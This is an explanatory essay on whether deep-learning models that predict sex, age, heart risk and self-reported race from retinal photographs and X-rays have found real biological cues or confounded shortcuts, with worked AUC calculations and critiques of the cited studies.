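# When AI Predicts What Humans Cannot See: Telling Discoveries from Shortcuts

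## What it means for a model to see something people cannot

Machine-learning models sometimes predict facts about a person from an image in which human experts can't see them. The best-known example is predicting sex from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of these photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, described a Google model that ranks the two photographs correctly in about 97% of such pairs.

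Patients' records list their sex, so the model's accuracy is easy to check. It is much harder to find out what in the photograph the model relies on, which is called its cue whether or not anyone has identified it. A cue is invisible if people given the same input cannot use it and so score at chance on the task. A model can score highly with an invisible cue whether that cue is a discovery or a shortcut. It may be a difference between male and female eyes that medicine has missed, or a difference between clinics or cameras that happened to photograph more patients of one sex.

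### How a classifier finds patterns nobody described

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for a label, here "male" or "female". It computes this probability through many layers of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called parameters, which start at random values. The network of Poplin and colleagues had 22 million of them. During training, the program computes a prediction for each photograph, compares it with the sex on record, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next photograph, and Google had about 1.8 million photographs. Because a network of this size can memorise its examples, the engineers kept some photographs out of training and stopped when performance on those no longer improved.

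*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) divides such a network into two parts. A long stack of layers turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer weights them and adds them up to make a prediction. The features have no names, and none of them corresponds to "width of the main artery" unless training happens to produce one that does.

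In older methods, a researcher chose what to measure, such as the angle between two vessels, and a statistical model related the measurements to the target, so the model could only use cues the researcher had already thought of. A deep learning model is guided only by the labels and can use any regularity in the pixels that lowers the error, however faint or widely spread across the picture. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), Korot, Pontikos and colleagues ran their model on photographs that retina specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. It still predicted sex correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 86.5% on the good photographs. They conclude that the model responds to variations in brightness too subtle for people to tell apart. That may be right, but the result is also roughly what one would expect if part of the cue had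 nothing to do with anatomy. Training doesn't separate relevant cues from irrelevant ones, so a difference between two cameras can lower the error just as well as a difference between two kinds of eye.

### AUC, the usual measure of success

Most results in this field are reported as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of positive cases that a test catches against the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags, as the cut-off between the two changes. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* also gives a simpler meaning for the area, which is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

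Take an invented example with three men (the positive cases) and three women (the negative ones), in order of the score that a model assigns for "male":

| Position | Recorded sex | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 0.9 |
| 2 | male | 0.7 |
| 3 | female | 0.6 |
| 4 | male | 0.4 |
| 5 | female | 0.3 |
| 6 | female | 0.2 |

Three men and three women make nine pairs. The men at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore all three women, which gives six correct pairs. The man at 0.4 outscores two women and falls below the one at 0.6. So eight pairs of nine are in the right order, and the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. In general, with $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases and with ties counting half,

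$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}+\tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{n_+\,n_-}$$

The number of correct pairs can also be calculated from the ranks alone. Counting from the bottom, the men rank 3rd, 5th and 6th, and these ranks sum to 14. The lowest possible sum for three cases is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The difference, 8, is the number of correct pairs. This count is Wilcoxon's U statistic, which Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 is equivalent to the area under the curve.

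AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is not the share of cases a model gets right. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model in the example is right about four of the six people, or 67%. Halving every score leaves the AUC at 0.89, but with the same cut-off the model now calls everybody female. Korot and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% for the same model on the same photographs, so it is a mistake to compare one study's AUC directly with another's accuracy.

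AUC measures how often a model would pick the man's eye from a pair, so the ophthalmologists' 51.6% can be compared with the model's 0.97, although the two figures come from different photographs. Delavari and colleagues also trained their own model on about 3,300 images, and it reached only 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. A second copy, trained on the same photographs with the "male" and "female" labels shuffled at random, did no better than chance (0.48 and 0.42). The procedure therefore does not produce accuracy when the labels are unrelated to the images. A model that beats chance on new patients has found something that goes with the label in that collection of images.

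### What the cue may be

A model may be detecting a property of the person that is directly related to what it predicts. Delavari and colleagues found that the blood vessels in men's retinas are on average slightly longer and more branched than in women's, and confirmed this on new photographs. A model that relied on this to predict sex would be detecting a sex difference in the eye.

The cue may instead be a proxy, a real property of the person that predicts the target only through another attribute. For example, signs of age in the retina predict heart disease because older people have more of it. The Google model estimated age with an average error of about 3.3 years, so a model that predicts heart attacks from the same photographs might be doing little more than estimating age. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that models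 could predict self-reported race (the category patients give for themselves) from X-rays. It then tested possible proxies, including body-mass index, bone density and the diseases the patients had.

The cue may instead be an acquisition artefact, a trace left in the image by the method, place or machine used to make it. Gichoya and colleagues considered differences in image quality and the markers in the corner of an X-ray. Part of Google's retinal collection came from a screening service with more than 300 clinics and several makes of camera. Staff had dilated the patient's pupils for about 40% of the pictures.

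A hypothetical example shows how well a model can score by relying on an artefact. Suppose two clinics of equal size each have their own camera, and 80% of the patients are men at the first and 80% are women at the second. A model that detects only the camera will rate every picture from the first clinic as more likely to be male. If a man and a woman are drawn at random, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that he comes from the first clinic and she from the second, in which case the model ranks them correctly. There is a 32% chance that they come from the same clinic and tie, which counts as half. The AUC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, although the model uses no information about the eye. Testing it on new patients from the same two clinics would give 0.80 again.

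The camera in this example is a confounder, a variable that varies with the target in the data and so lets a model predict the target without detecting it. Patient characteristics can also be confounders. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that women with diabetes are diagnosed at an older age than men and with more severe disease. In photographs from diabetes screening, a model might therefore predict sex better than chance by detecting the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Delavari and colleagues removed every diseased eye from their data to prevent this. Confounding depends on how the dataset was put together, so the camera would not predict sex if each clinic had equal numbers of men and women.

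Not every candidate fits neatly under one of these headings. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports guesses about the retinal model from the researchers' colleagues, ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve head to traces of mascara. Mascara is a fact about the person, but it would appear in the picture only because of how the picture was taken.

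A proxy or an artefact is a shortcut when it works on the data at hand but is not what the prediction was meant to rest on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word a little more narrowly, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions such as real-world use. The camera cue is a shortcut under that definition because it would fail at a third clinic. Signs of age might well not be, because older people have more heart disease wherever the model is tested. The wider definition is more useful for predictions about people. If a cardiologist hoped the photograph would reveal something new about a patient's arteries, a model that instead detects the patient's age is using a shortcut, even if it detects age reliably.

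### Real cues and legitimate ones

Discussions of these models often confuse whether a cue is real with whether it is legitimate to use. A cue is real if it reflects the person rather than how the picture was made, and if it still predicts the target in places that supplied no training data. A proxy can meet both conditions. Whether a cue is legitimate depends on whether it is an acceptable basis for the particular decision, which no AUC can establish.

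The value of predicting age, for example, depends on how the prediction is used. Poplin and colleagues started from the problem that, in one large registry of heart patients, fewer than 30% had all the data a standard ten-year risk score requires. When a record is missing, a photograph that can substitute for part of it may be useful. But a doctor who has the patient's date of birth gains nothing from a model that estimates age.

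Race is the harder case. Gichoya and colleagues write that the important issue is not the ability to predict self-reported race itself, but the risk that a model built to detect disease could pick up race unnoticed, in data where race and diagnosis are already correlated for bad reasons, and reproduce the pattern. Proof that the cue is real would not remove this worry and would arguably strengthen it. Glocker and colleagues distinguish encoding an attribute from using it. A model encodes an attribute if one can recover the attribute from the network's internal features, and uses it if the model's output depends on it. The same features can serve two tasks under different weights, so a network may encode race even if its final layer, which detects fluid around the lungs, does not use it.

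### Why an expert cannot settle the matter by looking

The usual way to catch a shortcut is to show an expert what the model relied on. Developers produce a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that contributed most to the prediction, and someone who can do the task judges whether those regions are relevant. If a model is supposed to detect fluid around the lungs and the map highlights a marker in the corner of the X-ray, a radiologist will see the problem at once. This works because the radiologist already has an idea of what the evidence should look like.

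Nobody has described the cue that lets a model predict sex from a photograph of the retina. Korot and colleagues note that clinicians are unaware of distinct differences between male and female retinas. The Google team had ophthalmologists review saliency maps for 100 photographs, and the maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The cue is probably there, but it could be the disc's size, edge or colour, or the way a certain camera renders a bright spot. Delavari and colleagues complain that saliency maps in general locate a feature without describing it.

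Inspection can still raise the suspicion of a shortcut. In the Google study, the maps for body-mass index and diastolic blood pressure were sometimes uniform and sometimes highlighted the circular border of the image. The team suggested that the signal was spread throughout the image, but a trace left by the camera could produce similar maps. An ophthalmologist who cannot judge body mass from a retina cannot tell which explanation is right.

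### Measured at chance, or assumed unable

All of this assumes that people cannot do the task, and the evidence for that varies a good deal. Delavari and colleagues tested whether people can tell sex from retinal photographs. In their experiment, 26 ophthalmologists each judged 100 pairs, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did the same and scored 52.0%. Neither group differed reliably from chance. The spread of the ophthalmologists' scores suggests that their true average was between about 49% and 54%, so they may have a very slight ability.

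It also tested people who had not been told what to look for. After roughly 15 minutes of instruction, both groups scored about 66%. In an online quiz by Dieck and colleagues, which began with a tutorial on the angles between vessels, 210 participants averaged 54% and the best reached around 70%. The team's model scored 82.9%. Whether a feature is "invisible" to people therefore depends on their training and on when they are tested.

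Other claims that people cannot do a task have less evidence behind them. Poplin and colleagues print 0.50 beside their 0.97, but 0.50 is the value for chance, not a score from any doctor. On identifying race from X-rays, Gichoya and colleagues refer to a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that the task is almost impossible, and Glocker and colleagues say that radiologists are incapable of it "or at least not trained for" it. Such beliefs are probably right more often than not, but radiologists have had little reason to try the task. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a reader study that tested radiologists directly. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, labelled 480 chest X-rays by race, sex and age band. They had no practice beforehand, no other information about the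 patients, and no hint of how many belonged to each group.

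## Sex, age and heart risk from photographs of the retina

Poplin and colleagues trained their models to predict several things from the same photographs. The models predicted sex and age far better than eye doctors had thought possible. Predicting major cardiac events, such as heart attacks, was the practical reason for the project, and the models did this about as well as an ordinary risk calculator. It is hard to tell whether the cardiac result is a discovery, because the models may be relying largely on age and sex.

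### What the Google models predicted

The training photographs came from 284,335 patients in two collections. The UK Biobank, a study that recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69, supplied 48,101 of them, most of them white and in fairly good health. EyePACS, the American eye-screening service, supplied the other 236,234, who were predominantly Hispanic and mostly had diabetes. The team tested the models on 12,026 more patients from the UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

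There was no established result to compare with, so for quantities such as age the team used a very simple baseline, which is to predict the group's average for every patient. In the UK Biobank this guess misses the true age by 7.06 years on average, and the model missed it by 3.26. The table gives the same comparison for other quantities. Its last column is $R^2$, the share of the variation between patients that the predictions account for:

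$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a patient's true value, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ is the group average. Predicting the average for every patient gives 0, and perfect predictions give 1.

| Quantity | Average error, model | Average error, baseline | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (UK Biobank) | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age (EyePACS) | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
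| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Body-mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

The abstract gives the systolic error as 11.23 mmHg, slightly lower than in the results. Either way, the model reduces the baseline error by about a fifth, compared with more than half for age. Its systolic predictions rose in step with the measured values up to about 150 mmHg and then levelled off, so they were too low for the patients with the highest pressure. Its predictions of body-mass index and HbA1c were only a little better than guessing the average. The AUC was 0.97 for sex in both test groups and 0.71 for current smoking, which only the UK Biobank had recorded.

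The abstract describes the two test groups as independent datasets. No test patient had supplied a training photograph, but both groups came from the same sources as the training data. This was therefore not external validation, which requires data from an institution that supplied none of the training data. As with the camera in the two-clinic example, a cue peculiar to the UK Biobank would have worked just as well on its test patients.

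Google's announcement, *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (Peng, 2018), described its heat maps as opening the "black box". Ophthalmologists who did not know what each map was for found the blood vessels highlighted in 95% of the maps for age and 98% of those for systolic pressure, which makes biological sense. However, the maps came from separate, smaller networks that the team built only for this purpose. They show which parts of the image those weaker networks used, and the stronger networks may have used others.

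### Why a proxy cannot easily explain the sex result

A model that predicted sex through a proxy would need one that separates men from women almost completely. Suppose a cue is either present or absent, and a share $p$ of the men and $q$ of the women have it. A model that detects only this cue ranks a random man above a random woman if he has it and she does not. If both have it or both lack it, they tie. So

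$$\mathrm{AUC}=p(1-q)+\tfrac12\left[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\right]=\tfrac12+\frac{p-q}{2}$$

A single yes-or-no trait could predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 only if the shares of men and women who have it differed by 94 percentage points, for example 97% of men and 3% of women. Smoking and diabetes differ far less than that between the sexes. Age cannot separate them either, since there are men and women of every age. The UK Biobank used a single model of camera, which rules out differences between camera models, the most obvious artefact. The calculation rules out any single weak shortcut but not a mixture of them, because a deep network can combine many weak cues.

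Dieck and colleagues used their own network to test one genetic explanation. Each cell in a typical woman's body switches off one of her two X chromosomes at random, which might leave a mosaic pattern in the light-sensitive cells of the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and no Y, so they cannot have this pattern. The network still classed 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, and the team dropped the explanation. Hormones, the shape of the eye and mascara remain possible explanations.

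Korot and colleagues, clinicians who wrote no code, tested sex prediction on patients from outside the training study. They uploaded 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. The model was 86.5% accurate on photographs taken later in the same study and 78.6% accurate on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, a specialist centre whose patients were older and much more often had eye disease. Answering "female" every time would have scored 54.2% at Moorfields, so the model kept most of its ability to predict sex.

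The fall in accuracy was concentrated in eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The model was right for 69.4% of the 108 photographs with foveal disease and 85.4% of the 144 without it. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea matters for predicting sex. They may be right, but eyes with foveal disease may also have damage elsewhere, and they look unlike most of the training photographs. Either could explain the difference.

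The 85.4% is arguably the more informative figure, because it comes from another institution and a newer camera. It is within about a point of the UK Biobank result, although with 144 eyes the margin of error is roughly six points either way. The settings were still similar, since the same company made both cameras and both groups of patients were British. The records were anonymous, so the team could not rule out that some people were in both datasets. In one UK Biobank test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the genetic sex, and the model's prediction matched the genetic sex. That is consistent with a biological cue, but it is a single case.

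Another model's performance fell more on new data. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (Prenner, 2021), a master's thesis that reviews earlier work, reports that the model's AUC for sex dropped from 0.96 on its own test set to 0.80 on the UK Biobank. It also reports that Google's model did about as well on Asian patients as on its original test groups. Sex is evidently detectable in more than one population, but how well a model detects it in a new one depends on the model and its training data.

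### How age and sex carry other predictions

Predictions that look just as surprising can turn out to be indirect predictions of sex or age, and testosterone is the clearest case. Researchers trained networks on retinal photographs of 3,000 Qatari citizens, all taken at one facility with one type of camera, and predicted testosterone with an $R^2$ of 0.54. Men have far more testosterone than women, and the same researchers could predict sex from these photographs with an AUC of 0.97.

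To test whether the testosterone model was only detecting sex, the researchers trained it again on women only and on men only. Because halving the data weakens any model, they also trained one on a random half of the whole group for comparison. That model reached an $R^2$ of 0.48, while the women-only model reached 0.03 and the men-only model 0.04. Among people of the same sex, the photograph gave almost no information about testosterone. In the same test for age, the models reached 0.86 on the random half, 0.89 for women and 0.86 for men, so the age model did not depend on detecting sex.

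The researchers also compared the network with a simple regression on each person's age and sex. The regression better predicted testosterone and relative fat mass, an estimate of body fat, while the network better predicted blood pressure, HbA1c and body-mass index. The researchers concluded that the retina holds information of its own about blood pressure, HbA1c and relative fat mass. The evidence is reasonably good for the first two but weaker for relative fat mass, which age and sex alone predicted better.

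Age is harder to remove, because patients can't be split into just two ages. The researchers divided their test patients into four age bands and compared the model's performance between them. Performance differed considerably for systolic pressure and HbA1c, which suggests that those predictions relied partly on age. The researchers cautioned that the comparison shows trends and doesn't establish the direction of cause.

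The model in Prenner's review whose AUC for sex fell to 0.80 may show the same effect. It also predicted height with an $R^2$ of 0.42 and haemoglobin with an $R^2$ of 0.56, but on the UK Biobank these fell to 0.08 and 0.06. Men are on average taller and have more haemoglobin, so if the model relied partly on sex for both predictions, losing some of its ability to detect sex would make them less accurate too. This is a guess, and a difference between the cameras could have had a similar effect.

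### Heart attacks and strokes

Heart risk is much more exposed to this problem than sex is. Age predicts it, and so does sex, since men have more heart attacks than women of the same age. Poplin and colleagues trained a further model to predict whether a patient would have a major cardiac event within five years. Only the UK Biobank had followed its participants, and only 631 of them had such an event. The note to the results counts 105 in the test group, although the main text gives 150. These are the AUCs on that group:

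| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Sex | 0.57 |
| Age | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 |
| Retinal photograph | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, systolic pressure, body-mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| The same five facts and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

The photograph predicted heart risk better than age alone. But it also carries rough information about sex, blood pressure and smoking, and a model could beat age by combining these without detecting anything new about the patient's arteries. The incremental value matters most to a doctor, meaning how much the photograph improves a prediction made from facts already known. Adding the photograph to five facts that need no blood test raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.73, and adding it to SCORE brought no improvement.

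With so few events, the test could not have detected a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the photograph ran from 0.65 to 0.74, and the team acknowledged that the intervals were wide. Peng also noted that the data contained only a few hundred events, and suggested that the work "may represent a new method of scientific discovery". That description is at least plausible for the prediction of sex. For heart risk, judging by these numbers, a photograph can roughly replace a short questionnaire and a blood-pressure cuff, which is useful where neither is available.

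### Traits the retina does not reveal

In the heart registry that the Google team cited, the item most often missing from patients' records was cholesterol, which needs a blood test. Cholesterol is also among the things that models predict worst from retinal photographs. Prenner obtained an $R^2$ of 0.016 for total cholesterol in the UK Biobank, and the Qatari models reached no more than 0.05 for any blood fat tested. Models can predict age and sex from the photographs, but almost every record already includes them.

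The results for HbA1c are less clear. Models predicted it with an $R^2$ of 0.34 in the Qatari group, 0.09 in Google's mostly diabetic patients and 0.058 in Prenner's work on the UK Biobank. The Qatari models also predicted glucose and insulin poorly. The participants had not fasted before the glucose test, and some took drugs that lower glucose or blood fats, either of which could hide a real relationship.

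A model can fail to predict a trait even when the photographs contain information about it. Korot and colleagues could not predict age because their service could only sort patients into categories, but other models estimate it to within about three years. The evidence that the photographs lack information about cholesterol is stronger, because the teams that failed to predict it had models that predicted age well from the same photographs.

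### Retinal heart scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer work uses more data and larger networks. RETFound is a foundation model that was trained on a very large number of unlabelled retinal images and can then be adapted to particular tasks. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) compared it with DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained on ordinary pictures, at predicting disease within three years. RETFound did better on every heart and stroke task. But its AUC was lower on the UK Biobank than on the first test set, falling from 0.796 to 0.674 for heart failure, from 0.732 to 0.594 for heart attack and from 0.754 to 0.586 for stroke.

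Such a fall could happen even if the model did not rely on an artefact. Everyone in the UK Biobank was between 40 and 69 at recruitment, and a score that depends on age will rank people less well when their ages are closer together. Age alone reached 0.66 for cardiac events in Google's UK Biobank data. The comparison is rough because the outcomes and follow-up periods differ, but the model's 0.594 for heart attack gives little reason to think that it detects much beyond age.

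Syed, Trucco and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, studied 6,127 people with type 2 diabetes in Scotland, where diabetic patients have their retinas photographed routinely. In the test group of 1,241 people, 288 had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. The retinal score and the standard American risk equation both had an AUC of 0.697. The two scores were strongly correlated (0.66), as one would expect if both depend heavily on the same risk factors. Combining them with a genetic risk score raised the AUC to 0.728, but that comparison adds the photograph and the genes at once, so it does not isolate the photograph's contribution. The genetic score had almost no correlation with the retinal one (0.05), so this model did not detect inherited heart risk.

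In a larger study, *Retinal photographs to predict life’s essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification*, Zhao, Yong and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate a standard heart-health score that combines diet, exercise, sleep, smoking and four medical measurements. They then followed 25,750 other UK Biobank participants for a median of more than twelve years. The quarter of people with the best retinal scores had cardiovascular events at 0.30 times the rate of the quarter with the worst. Adjusting for age, sex, income, ethnicity, education and alcohol raised this ratio to 0.70, and also adjusting for the heart-health score measured in the ordinary way raised it to 0.80. Much of the apparent protection therefore reflected information available without a photograph, though the remaining association was still statistically significant.

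The remainder did little to improve prediction. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the C-index, which extends the AUC to follow-up over time. It is a measure of how often, of two people, the one who falls ill sooner had the higher predicted risk. Adding the retinal score to the ordinary one raised the C-index for cardiovascular events by 0.001. In a sample this large, an effect can be statistically reliable but too small to change which patients a doctor would treat.

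The most developed product is Reti-CVD, from the Korean company Mediwhale. Its developers trained the network to predict calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, as measured by CT. These deposits are a sign of the disease itself, so they are a better-motivated target than a questionnaire. In *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories*, Thakur, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested Reti-CVD on 49,611 UK Biobank participants who took no cholesterol-lowering drugs. Five of the seven authors work for Mediwhale or consult for it. Reti-CVD's C-index was 0.64, against 0.65 for QRISK3, the calculator that British doctors use.

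They also sorted people into bands by QRISK3 score. Within each band, people whom the retinal score rated high-risk had more events than the others, by 3.4 percentage points in the lowest band and 5.0 in the highest. This difference could arise even if the retinal score added no information to QRISK3, because the bands are wide. The lowest covers every ten-year risk under 7.5%, and a retinal score that tracked age would pick out the older people within it, whose exact QRISK3 scores are higher too. Adjusting for the exact score avoids this problem, and an earlier study of the same product did so. Rho, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Positioning and Implementation of a Deep-Learning Retinal Biomarker (Reti-CVD)*, report that in that study the retinal score was still independently associated with events, and that adding it to QRISK3 modestly improved discrimination.

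The practical gain is limited in any case. British guidelines recommend offering a statin at a ten-year risk of 10% or more. Thakur and colleagues found 8,215 people below that threshold whom the retinal score rated high-risk, and 7.7% of them had an event, so as a group they were still below it. The researchers call the added clinical value modest.

The UK Biobank may also not be a fair test of this product. Thakur and colleagues state that nobody used it to develop the model or set its cut-offs, but Rho and colleagues write that the earlier study had optimised its cut-offs on that cohort, which would inflate the results there. They also warn that the network may partly encode differences in image quality and camera hardware between centres. Most of the evidence comes from one research group, and no randomised trial has shown that patients do better when doctors have the score. One prospective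 study found that repeated photographs of the same person give almost identical scores, but so would a score that measured only age.

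## Self-reported race from X-rays and other scans

Sex is a biological trait, so a network could plausibly detect it in an image of an eye. Gichoya and colleagues define race, by contrast, as a social, political and legal construct that combines how other people see a person with how that person identifies. Their labels are self-reported, and hospitals record them differently. The team left out Hispanic patients because the datasets coded them inconsistently, and groups such as Native Americans because there were too few patients to analyse. The models therefore learned to classify people only as Black, White or Asian.

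### How accurately the models predict race

The main experiments used three large collections of chest X-rays, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Stanford, and Emory University in Atlanta. Each holds more than 220,000 images. Black patients make up 17% of the Boston collection, 5% of Stanford's and 47% of Emory's. The team trained a network on each collection, then tested it on new patients from the same place and, as external validation, on patients from the other two. Google's retinal models had no external validation. The table gives the AUC for telling Black patients from everyone else.

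| Trained on | Tested on Boston | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Stanford | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Emory | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Other network designs scored between 0.94 and 0.99 within a single collection. Scores fell very little when the models were tested at another hospital. The largest drop was for Asian patients, for whom the networks trained in Boston and Stanford fell to about 0.91 at Emory.

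The results on other kinds of scan were lower. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections, and the team's CT model scored each one and averaged the scores for each patient. It reached 0.96 on scans from the lung-screening trial that supplied its training data, 0.87 on scans from Emory and 0.90 on scans from Stanford, although the Stanford test included only 23 Black patients. Side views of the neck gave about 0.92, and mammograms gave 0.81. There were more than 86,000 mammograms, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the lower figure. That figure is also uncertain, because *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, gives 0.84 in one table and 0.91 in another.

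### Whether radiologists can do the same

Gichoya and colleagues do not report testing radiologists on this task. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, says in an MIT article that "radiologists cannot detect self-reported race from a chest X-ray", but her claim is not a measured result.

The closest thing to a measurement of whether radiologists can see race in X-rays is a study in which three of them labelled 480 chest X-rays. An AI model trained on X-rays and text together predicted race and age more accurately than they did, but that does not show the radiologists were at chance. They also had no practice, and brief instruction was enough to raise people above chance at telling sex from retinal photographs. Radiologists with current training probably cannot see the cue for race, but the evidence is weaker than it is for sex in retinal photographs.

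### Looking for a proxy

If the models were inferring race from body build, a model given only a patient's body-mass index should predict race about as well as one given the X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues ran this kind of test for several possible proxies.

| Information given to the model | Patients | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Stanford chest X-rays | 0.55 |
| 14 disease labels | Boston chest X-rays | 0.61 |
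| 14 disease labels | Stanford chest X-rays | 0.57 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory chest X-rays | 0.65 |

None of these predicts race nearly as well as the image models do. The team also checked whether race could be predicted from whether a hospital had recorded a patient's body-mass index, and it could not (0.52).

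They then held some of the proxies constant. Among Emory patients in the same band of body-mass index, the image model still had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. Among Boston patients whose X-rays showed no disease, its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.95. The X-rays might also show the accumulated effects of poverty, stress and worse medical care. If so, race should be easier to detect in older patients, who have been exposed for longer. Banerjee and colleagues trained and tested networks in five age bands and found no such trend. For Black patients, the AUC was 0.91 between ages 20 and 40 and 0.93 above 80.

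Bone density was a plausible explanation, because Black Americans have denser bones on average than White Americans. Bone appears bright on an X-ray, so the team capped every pixel at 60% of full brightness and trained new networks on the resulting images. These still reached 0.96 in Boston and 0.94 at Stanford. The test does not fully rule out bone, because capping evens out a bone's brightness but may leave its outline. The team acknowledged that they could not check how much bone remained.

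The disease test has a similar weakness. Its fourteen yes-or-no labels summarize a chest very roughly. The label for an enlarged heart, for example, does not record the heart's size, which the X-ray shows. So these experiments rule out only the recorded versions of the proxies, taken alone or a few at a time. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible.

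That possibility deserves some arithmetic, because weak cues add up faster than one might expect. Suppose that a trait follows a bell curve in each of two groups, and that the averages differ by $d$ standard deviations. If a model combines $n$ such traits that vary independently of one another, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With $d=0.2$, a single trait gives an AUC of only 0.56, about the same as body-mass index. Two hundred of them give 0.98. Real traits overlap, so it would take more than two hundred, but an X-ray contains a great many measurable details. A list of proxies that each score 0.55 therefore does not show that proxies in general are irrelevant.

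### Results that fit less well

Gichoya and colleagues trained one model on Boston data in which every racial group had the same distribution of diseases. Its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.97 for the original result. The lower figure appears in a table, but the article's text does not discuss it. I think the more likely explanation is that matching the groups left far fewer images to train on, rather than that disease explains much of the original result. The disease labels alone predict race with an AUC of at most 0.61, so equalising them should not lower the AUC this much.

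A control model trained on a random sample of the same size would have resolved this question, as one did for testosterone in the Qatari photographs.

Performance also fell, but stayed above chance, when the team tested a model on CheXphoto, a set of photographs of the Stanford X-rays. Photographing an X-ray alters its brightness and adds glare, so the cue may lie in fine differences in brightness. Performance could also have fallen simply because networks do worse on images unlike those they were trained on.

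The third result comes from Jabbour and colleagues, who tried to predict race from 1,296 chest X-rays and reached an AUC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79). They had first trained their network on the Boston and Stanford collections, then adjusted only its final layers on their own images. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that mismatched labels between the datasets lowered the score. A simpler explanation is that a network whose early layers are fixed can only reweight features it already has, and 1,296 images are few to learn from. Gichoya and colleagues also mention a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that could not identify patients' race.

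### Where in the image the information lies

The team next looked for the cue by deleting some of the information in the images and training new networks on what was left. Any image is a sum of patterns that change slowly across it, such as the outline of the chest, and patterns that change quickly, such as fine texture. The team used a Fourier transform, which separates these patterns by how fast they change, to delete some of them.

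Networks given only the coarse patterns did well until the images were extremely blurred. Networks given only the fine patterns did well even when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. No single frequency band was essential, since the AUC for distinguishing White patients from the rest stayed at 0.82 or above whichever band Banerjee and colleagues removed.

Shrinking the images gave a similar result. The AUC for Black patients was 0.96 at 160 by 160 pixels, 0.84 at 40 by 40 and still 0.63 at 4 by 4. An image of sixteen grey squares has no visible anatomy, but it preserves the overall brightness, the patient's rough build and the technician's framing of the chest, which is not a property of the patient.

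Banerjee and colleagues also cut each X-ray into nine equal squares and trained a network on one square at a time. These are the AUCs for White patients against the rest:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

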